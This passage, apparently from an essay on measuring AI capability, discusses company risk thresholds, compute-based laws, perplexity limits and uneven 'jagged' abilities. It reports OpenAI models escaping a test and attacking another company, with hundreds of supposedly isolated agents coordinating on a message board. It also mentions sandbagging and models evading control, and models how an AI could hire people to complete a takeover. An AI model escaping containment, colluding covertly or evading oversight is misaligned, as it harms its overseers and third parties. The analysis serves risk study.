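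| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or causes "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

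The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising, because OpenAI came close to its own upper limit for cybersecurity in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) disagreed about whether this met the Critical threshold. One suggested that a model might have to find a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack fell short of the threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI has since said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model.

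The wording is vague. But experts can debate which kind of software flaw a model can exploit without agreeing on what intelligence is, and that question is much easier to settle than whether the model is superintelligent.

### Why the companies chose lists

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI put other abilities on a separate research list because it understood them less well or lacked good tests for them. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Even a very dangerous ability can therefore go untracked if nobody can measure it well.

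The risks a company lists also depend on who will read the document. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework downgraded or excluded important risks, starting with persuasion. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

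These reasons concern testing and law, not whether intelligence is one thing. The lists seem to have come from the need for something an engineer can check before a release. But they fit what critics of a single scale had said, because each threshold, like Carlsmith's, is a minimum for one ability, so nobody has to weigh a model's skill at hacking against its skill in biology.

Testing has turned out to be harder than the first policies assumed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In the current policy, Anthropic admits that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations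 will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it calls for a strong argument that the model is safe. The thresholds remain, but deciding whether a model has crossed one now depends more on judgement than on a test score.

### The threshold for AI research

AI research is the only ability on these lists that could rapidly improve all the others. Anthropic says it assesses AI research before fields such as energy and robotics partly because faster AI research could make every other threat on its list "develop very quickly". It also says that AI systems are probably already strong in this field, and that the field is easier to assess. The first reason is the growth premise applied to AI research instead of intelligence, much as Chalmers's version applies it to a self-amplifying capacity G.

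Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, as long as automation is plausibly a major cause.

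Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 18 times. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The bottlenecks that Kelly and Thorstad described are one reason.

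OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up in research, so a threefold speed-up would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The companies also measure from different starting points. So two people who agree exactly on how fast AI is improving could still disagree about whether it has entered the dangerous feedback loop.

Anthropic's second case, the most important item in its list of separate abilities, also reintroduces a single scale. It refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", and measuring the rate of that progress requires a combined index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic used its internal version of Epoch AI's index for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

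AI research also requires several abilities. Researchers have to think of a question, choose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. The ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing is especially hard to test, because experts disagree about which ones are.

Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences only 77 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about nine points either way, so a model that scored 85 per cent would not be clearly better than people.

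Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the supporting evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group evaluated for GPT-5.5, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two outside evaluators.

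Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. This would help, but AI's share of the work does not measure how fast the research is progressing. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while the company's experiments still took as long as before.

### Training compute in the law

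Lawmakers need to know which models a law covers before anyone has tested them, so they have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. These thresholds place every model on a single scale, and a model's position on that scale can be enough to decide whether the law applies.

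None of these laws equates computing power with intelligence. In Europe, a company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and regulators can add smaller models because of their test results or number of users. California's law uses computing power to determine which models it covers, but it also defines catastrophic risk by listing particular dangers for developers to look for. These include expert help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws.

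Computing power is easy to count but a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 operations and so fell below the American threshold.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computer clusters. Another user pointed out that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. Either way, the problem will grow. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about two years.

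### Perplexity as a measure of general intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist recommended a different single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity describes a language model after pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

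Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's suggestion that perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expected important new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he did not know what they would be and said that developers might not be testing for them.

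There is good reason to have a general scale as well as a list of dangers, because a list contains only the dangers somebody has thought of, while a scale can indicate that something new is likely. But a scale doesn't show what to prepare for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's graph.

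The graph covers 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own collection. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Taken alone, this would be far above both Anthropic's twofold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold one. But Mowshowitz points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. Progress in those years was slow only on this measure, so the sevenfold figure probably exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up.

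Kaplan replied with three objections and figures from Anthropic's own capability index, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first objection is that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it would have stopped the more capable o3.

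Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Perplexity heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to a token that then occurs. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a trillion. Each one has a loss of about 27.6, which raises the average loss by 0.055. That would cancel two and a half years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate, but the model could still do almost everything it did before.

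Kaplan warned that companies might respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one company divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their models' losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided the companies also used the same text.

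Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress that comes after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways to slow development. Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His proposal therefore combines two general scales, loss and overall capability, with a short list of specific abilities or effects. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the work on new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

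Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". As a company's chief scientist, he is thus proposing to measure and prevent the intelligence explosion that Good described, and his proposal does not require anyone to decide when a machine is more intelligent than a person.

### Superintelligence in a bill

The comparison with people came up again in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. In an interview with Cappelletti (2026) for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders asked whether people really want a machine that could escape human control once it "becomes smarter than human beings".

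Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a "broad range" of fields, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

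The first definition makes the comparison premise part of a criminal offence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It does not specify which humans the system must match or how many domains count as a broad range. Matching humans is also a much lower standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A model that does as well as an average adult at mathematics, translation, programming and law could qualify, and such models already exist. The magazine *Reason* made this criticism in November 2026, arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

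The second definition needs no ranking of minds and is close to Critch and Krueger's idea of a technology that nobody can stop. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Someone would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and the bill also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to the summary, a new federal agency would have to ensure the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. These are easier to test for, but they bring back the problem of scope, because current models can already carry out cyberattacks.

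Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to cover systems close to today's, since it would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had written its rules. An expert board would advise the agency and could help define the bill's vague terms, but a developer facing prison would want to know what they meant in advance. *Reason* reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address only the growth premise, and lawyers would have to define self-improvement instead of intelligence.

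Six days after Sanders and Casar presented the bill, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the new term, "Super Intelligence", applies across federal agencies. The government's term now covers any AI system, including those that nobody wants to ban.

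### Dangers that fall between the thresholds

A list of separate thresholds can miss a system that is fairly good at everything. For example, an operation might have four steps, all of which have to succeed, and a policy might trigger a warning when a model can do any one of them 80 per cent of the time. A model just below 80 per cent on every step would not trigger the warning, though it could sometimes complete the whole operation.

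| | Break in | Stay hidden | Raise money | Persuade insiders | Whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% |

If the steps are independent, model B is about 40 times as likely to succeed, but only model A crosses a threshold. The objection is serious for anyone who replaced "intelligence" with a list of separate abilities, because Bostrom's argument depended on abilities that support one another.

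The best reply is to test the whole operation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such a test for biological weapons. Testers have novices simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Shevlane and colleagues had also recommended judging a model by its whole profile of abilities, and noted that it might get people or other AI systems to supply an ability it lacked.

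Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems similarly requires no single exceptional ability. It requires a moderate capacity for independent action and for "subterfuge", together with heavy reliance on the system and extensive access to sensitive assets. The reliance and access conditions reflect power that people have already given the system, which critics of the advantage premise said arguments from intelligence leave out. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

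Someone still has to think of an operation before it can be tested, and testing is hardest when the abilities are spread across many systems. When METR investigated the July attack by OpenAI's models, it found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Testing one agent's hacking skill would have revealed little about what hundreds of them would do together.

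## 2025–2026: Uneven abilities and the case for risk

A policy with a separate threshold for each ability assumes that an AI system can be strong in one field and weak in another. By 2025, regular users of language models had seen this. The same system might answer doctoral-level science questions and then fail at something a child could do. This is usually called jaggedness, meaning that an AI system is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that seem no harder.

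*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "jagged" to a 2023 study of office workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of that study, published a well-known diagram of the idea, in which a dashed line joins tasks that people find about equally hard and the limit of what AI can do zigzags across it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar observation in 1988, when he noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation and basic perception took far more.

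Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to human performance, so a model would be smooth if it were equally far above the human average at everything. Their index measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below that average on each task, then takes the standard deviation of those numbers. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on competition mathematics and 1.02 below the average person on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. Its successor scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the same human baselines, which gives an index of 0.91, so it was both better and smoother. Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration.

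### Why the gaps might last

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner addressed people who mostly expected AI to become very powerful soon. Many of them thought the gaps in its abilities would close, because once AI could automate AI research, it would use that research to get better at whatever it did badly. Toner said they might be right but were skipping over what might happen before then.

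Toner criticised a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as the purest example of this habit. The chart shows computing power rising over time, and its vertical axis labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The line then continues to an automated AI researcher. Toner called this "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". She cited evidence that in 2024 the best models got about half the questions right on a test of doctoral-level science, yet struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Because no pupil of any age has that combination of abilities, those models can't be matched to a school level.

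Toner suggested four reasons AI abilities could stay uneven. First, some work is harder to check than other work. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof or a program that runs, but nobody knows for years whether a business strategy was good. Second, a model needs the background to a task in a form it can read. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research money at Georgetown University has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Third, in some settings, opponents such as customers, hackers or enemy armies try to trick the system. Fourth, some work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. She doubted that a system without such experience could advise him well.

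The journalist Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, offers a related explanation. Engineers often train robots in simulation because it is fast and cheap. The company Figure taught a robot to walk this way, and the skill transferred to a real robot without changes. Many other skills transfer less well because the simulation leaves out something important. Lee thinks language models have the same problem in fields such as law and sales, where practice tasks resemble the real job less closely than they do in programming.

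These explanations are about how developers train AI now, so they are more useful for predicting which abilities will come late than which will never come. Toner used them this way, saying that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with AI being disruptive and risky long before that. The order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal if AI becomes good at designing weapons before it becomes good at defending against them. She wanted people to push now on using AI for safety research and biological defence, because those abilities may not arrive in time on their own.

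Her point about opponents also affects the advantage premise. If an AI tried to take control, people would try to stop it, and they would look for its blind spots. A system that does brilliantly in a cooperative laboratory may do much worse against opponents.

### Whether people are general

Two months after Toner's talk, two of the best-known figures in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the idea makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general," he said, "but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

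Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he thought the human brain is general in the way Turing's idealised computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. People may play chess badly, but he was more struck that they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

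LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing's computer, and say it would not matter if they were, because people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

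This is a good reply to Hassabis's first argument, because being able to compute anything eventually doesn't help when there is limited time to act. For example, a clerk with a rulebook and unlimited paper could work out every move a chess program makes, but would die long before finishing the game.

However, the claim about the sliver proves less than it seems to. There are about 2^1,000,000 ways to answer yes or no to each of the roughly one million combinations of 20 switches, and nearly all of them are arbitrary lists with no pattern. People could never learn most of these lists, but nobody would want to, and failing to learn them doesn't make anyone less intelligent. Intelligence can be general without extending to every conceivable task. Yudkowsky had made much the same reply when Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite.

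Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares take this middle position in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they answer yes, but add that generality comes in degrees and that humans are not fully general. Yudkowsky had earlier made the point with bees and beavers. Here they use falcons and sperm whales, which people have outflown and outdived in machines they designed. They consider AlphaGo's method more general than Deep Blue's, because a variant of it could also play excellent chess and Atari games.

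Yudkowsky and Soares judge a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They illustrate the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been, avoid traffic, and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't say how to count the challenges or environments a mind can handle.

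Neither camp thinks people can learn everything, and both care about the ability to learn. They disagree mostly over whether "general" is a good name for the broad but limited ability people have. LeCun's chess example offers little reassurance to anyone worried about AI. If people are bad at chess because of how brains search and remember, they may be bad at war or finance for the same reasons, and a machine without those limits could far surpass them. In the same podcast, LeCun said that being intelligent doesn't imply wanting to dominate. This is Pinker's objection about motives, and it doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists.

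### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, and that the existing definitions are inadequate. They say researchers should aim instead for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the well-known ones for failing at least one of these tests. They consider Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by human abilities, which they say are not general. OpenAI's reference to most economically valuable work would, they argue,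 require testers to keep up with an endless list of jobs. The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal", which is what Hassabis had accused LeCun of doing.

An SAI system could adapt until it exceeded people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly it learns. This resembles Chollet's 2019 definition, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark. Like Kelly, they expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and they argue that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry.

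SAI is no less alarming than AGI. The tasks people can do include hacking, persuasion, military strategy and AI research, so an SAI system could learn to beat us at all of them. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, except that his definition requires a system to outperform people, not just to be able to learn to. Specialisation doesn't make SAI safer, since one adaptable system could produce a separate specialist for each job. Critics of the idea of general intelligence have therefore made the comparison premise a research goal, though they don't predict when anyone will reach it.

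Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to decide how useful each skill is. Until someone does, their measure, like earlier ones, can't rank a system that learns languages faster against one that learns laboratory work faster.

### What a silly mistake proves

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a machine can make mistakes no person would make without being far less intelligent than us, because intelligence is not a single scale. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" because it resembles our own, without implying that it is better or worse than AI. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we are not used to. It may even do so within one field, following a brilliant insight with an error that few people would make.

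Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had identified the original correctly gives an absurd answer. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood anything, but a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that people lack general intelligence.

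Chilson and Schwitzgebel take part of this from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed people in some ways and fall far short in others. Schneider warns that people who expect a human-like AI to signal that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead us to miss signs of a very capable system. Critics usually reject a single scale of intelligence to calm fears about AI, but here the same objection is a reason for vigilance.

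In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) argues that people who judge AI by its worst performance will see slow progress, because every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. By the time a very uneven system's worst performance matches a person's, its average performance will be far above that person's. Coey describes waiting for the silly mistakes to stop as closer to the opposite of caution, even though it may look cautious.

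An AI system's strange mistakes can still protect people who find and use them, as members of the public did against OpenAI's Dota 2 program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say how much protection this would give. People would have to find a blind spot before the developers, or the system itself, could fix it.

### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Chollet objects to the single scale for a different reason. In March 2026 posts, reprinted at length on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he wrote that people wrongly picture intelligence as a quantity without limit, like height. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A learner turns information into skill but cannot get more out of the information than it contains. He compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement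 hardly matters. Chollet thinks clever people are close to this limit but not at it. He expects machines to have greater speed and better memory too, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from their tools.

Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master a skill and a clever person needs 125. No machine could then learn the skill with more than a fifth fewer examples than the person needs. If this is true of most skills, the growth premise fails for intelligence in Chollet's sense, because each improvement would bring a system closer to a limit only slightly above human ability.

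But a machine that read its examples in a second would easily beat the person who took a week, even if its efficiency were the same or lower. It could also pass the skill to a thousand copies of itself. Chollet doesn't deny these advantages but classes them as something other than intelligence, so his limit on intelligence doesn't limit what machines can do. LeCun had attributed the human weakness at chess to memory, but people could lose a war for the same reason.

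Smith takes the limit seriously, having suggested something similar a year earlier. He replies that AI could transform the economy anyway, because companies can build more data centres and run more copies. AI could also collect the unwritten tricks that thousands of workers know, such as those that make the German company Zeiss so good at making mirrors for chipmaking machines. Neither advantage requires a machine to be much smarter than a person. Smith is writing about productivity, but both advantages would also be useful to a power-seeking system.

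Smith also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the ceiling, which is about luck. They think people in many fields are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, and they expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. This seems plausible for a single election, but a small edge adds up over repeated contests. A side with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. Whether a slight lead gives power therefore depends on how often the same sort of contest recurs and whether one early loss could end the series.

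### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a single scale of intelligence in their 2025 book. In the supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn energy into motion. Similarly, they call something intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome.

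They argue that prediction has an objective score, but not every scoring rule favours honest forecasts. Suppose rain has an 80 per cent chance, and a forecaster's score is proportional to the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecast of 80 per cent rain and 20 per cent dry scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the dry days.) Claiming certainty of rain scores 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards false confidence.

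The logarithm of the probability works better. With natural logarithms, the honest forecast averages −0.50 and a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain averages −0.54. A forecaster who claims certainty will sooner or later be wrong and score minus infinity. The logarithm also gives the same total whether we ask about rain and wind together or one after the other, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no other rule has both properties.

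Skill at steering, or bringing about chosen outcomes, doesn't determine which outcomes a mind pursues. Two minds that predict very well will make similar predictions because they are predicting the same world, but two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can want opposite results. More data and computing power can correct a wrong prediction without anyone knowing what was wrong. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, because observing the world doesn't reveal whether a goal is right or wrong. This is a new form of the orthogonality thesis, and it explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more capable AI to become more accurate without becoming better disposed towards us.

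Dividing intelligence into prediction and steering addresses several critics' objections, because someone can accept the division without believing in g, in a general faculty, or in a machine that resembles a person. The stock market predicts share prices better than nearly anyone, and a chess program steers a chessboard better than anyone, though neither is much like a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on the word "intelligence" and invite readers to think of AI as "artificial prediction and steering".

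It doesn't restore a complete scale, though. The logarithmic rule scores two forecasters objectively on the same questions, but if one is better at weather and the other at elections, their total scores depend on how many questions of each kind we ask. Measuring steering has the same problem. Defining intelligence as steering also makes the advantage premise nearly true by definition, as Legg and Hutter's definition does.

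They also doubt that anyone can build a machine that only predicts, because good prediction requires choosing experiments and deciding what to think about next, both forms of steering. This challenges Bengio's Scientist AI. The argument shows that prediction needs some planning, but not that the planning must extend to taking control of anything. For example, a system that chooses which of two experiments to run may have no goal beyond finding the answer.

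### Six abilities

Whether uneven abilities weaken the case for risk depends on which abilities the harm requires. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may need people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape human control. But they also suggest that a system with great skill and little common sense could pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, or help someone who wants to do damage. They add that complex attacks combine several skills, so improvement in a model's weakest abilities may be a warning sign even if its best ones stay the same.

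A hypothetical operation has six parts, each needing a different ability, and two AI systems both average a 75 per cent success rate across them. One system is equally good at all six parts, while the other is excellent at four, mediocre at winning allies and poor at physical work. If the parts are independent, each system's chance of completing the whole operation is the product of its six success rates.

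| | Design | Hacking | Planning | AI research | Winning allies | Physical work | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 18% |
| Uneven system | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Uneven system with hired people | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Unevenness more than halves the danger of a harm that needs all six abilities, which is the best case for the critics. If taking control of the world requires all six at once, a system that is hopelessly weak in one will probably fail, however strong it is in the others.

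Other harms need only one ability at a very high level, so a system's weakest ability is irrelevant. Suppose designing a new virus requires a success rate of at least 90 per cent at design, and shutting down a power grid requires the same at hacking. The uneven system can do both, while the even system can do neither, although their averages are equal. Armstrong's dangerous specialist poses this kind of risk.

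The third row is the most important, because a system can get help. Coey uses a similar model to explain how companies might profit from uneven AI by giving each task to whichever does it better, a person or the machine. Here the uneven system hires people for the two jobs it does badly, and they succeed at each 70 per cent of the time. This raises its chance of success from 8 to 40 per cent, more than twice the even system's. The even system gains nothing from hiring the same people, because it is already better than they are at every job. So unevenness, which made the operation less likely to succeed when the system worked alone, makes it more likely to succeed once the system can hire people.

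The risk of exposure and the difficulty of dividing jobs both reduce that figure. If each of the two groups of helpers has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the operation, the chance of success falls from 40 to about 20 per cent, roughly the even system's level. Coey also notes that some tasks come bundled together, so a person who wins allies may also have to do the planning that goes with it. If the hired people have to do both, the chance of success is 29 per cent instead of 40, before counting the risk of exposure.

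An uneven system could also fill its gaps by doing research. If its research closed half the distance between each weak ability and 95 per cent every year, winning allies would go from 50 to 72.5 per cent in the first year and physical work from 20 to 57.5, so the chance of success at all six would rise from 8 to 34 per cent. After two years it would be 52 per cent. An even system that improved at the same rate would reach 38 and then 53 per cent, so the initial gaps would hardly matter by then. This is the argument Toner heard from people who expect jaggedness to disappear, and one reason companies set a separate threshold for AI research. But the rate is an assumption. If closing half of each gap took ten years instead of one, because the system had to learn from slow experiments, people would have far longer to notice and respond.

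The index that Morris and colleagues propose can't distinguish these cases because it measures how uneven a system's abilities are, not which ones are weak. A system gets the same index whether its two weak abilities are physical work and winning allies or hacking and design, but it could hire someone to move boxes much more easily than to break into a bank. They recommend publishing the whole profile of abilities along with the index, and the profile is more useful for judging danger.

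### Proofs and dishwashers

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed that it was valid.

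Five days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported results from a very different test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But no model could load a dishwasher reliably, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

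The contrast fits Toner's explanation. A proof in Lean is about the easiest kind of work to check, while laundry is physical and every pile is different. The contrast also shows how little we can infer about a machine's other abilities from a mathematical result.

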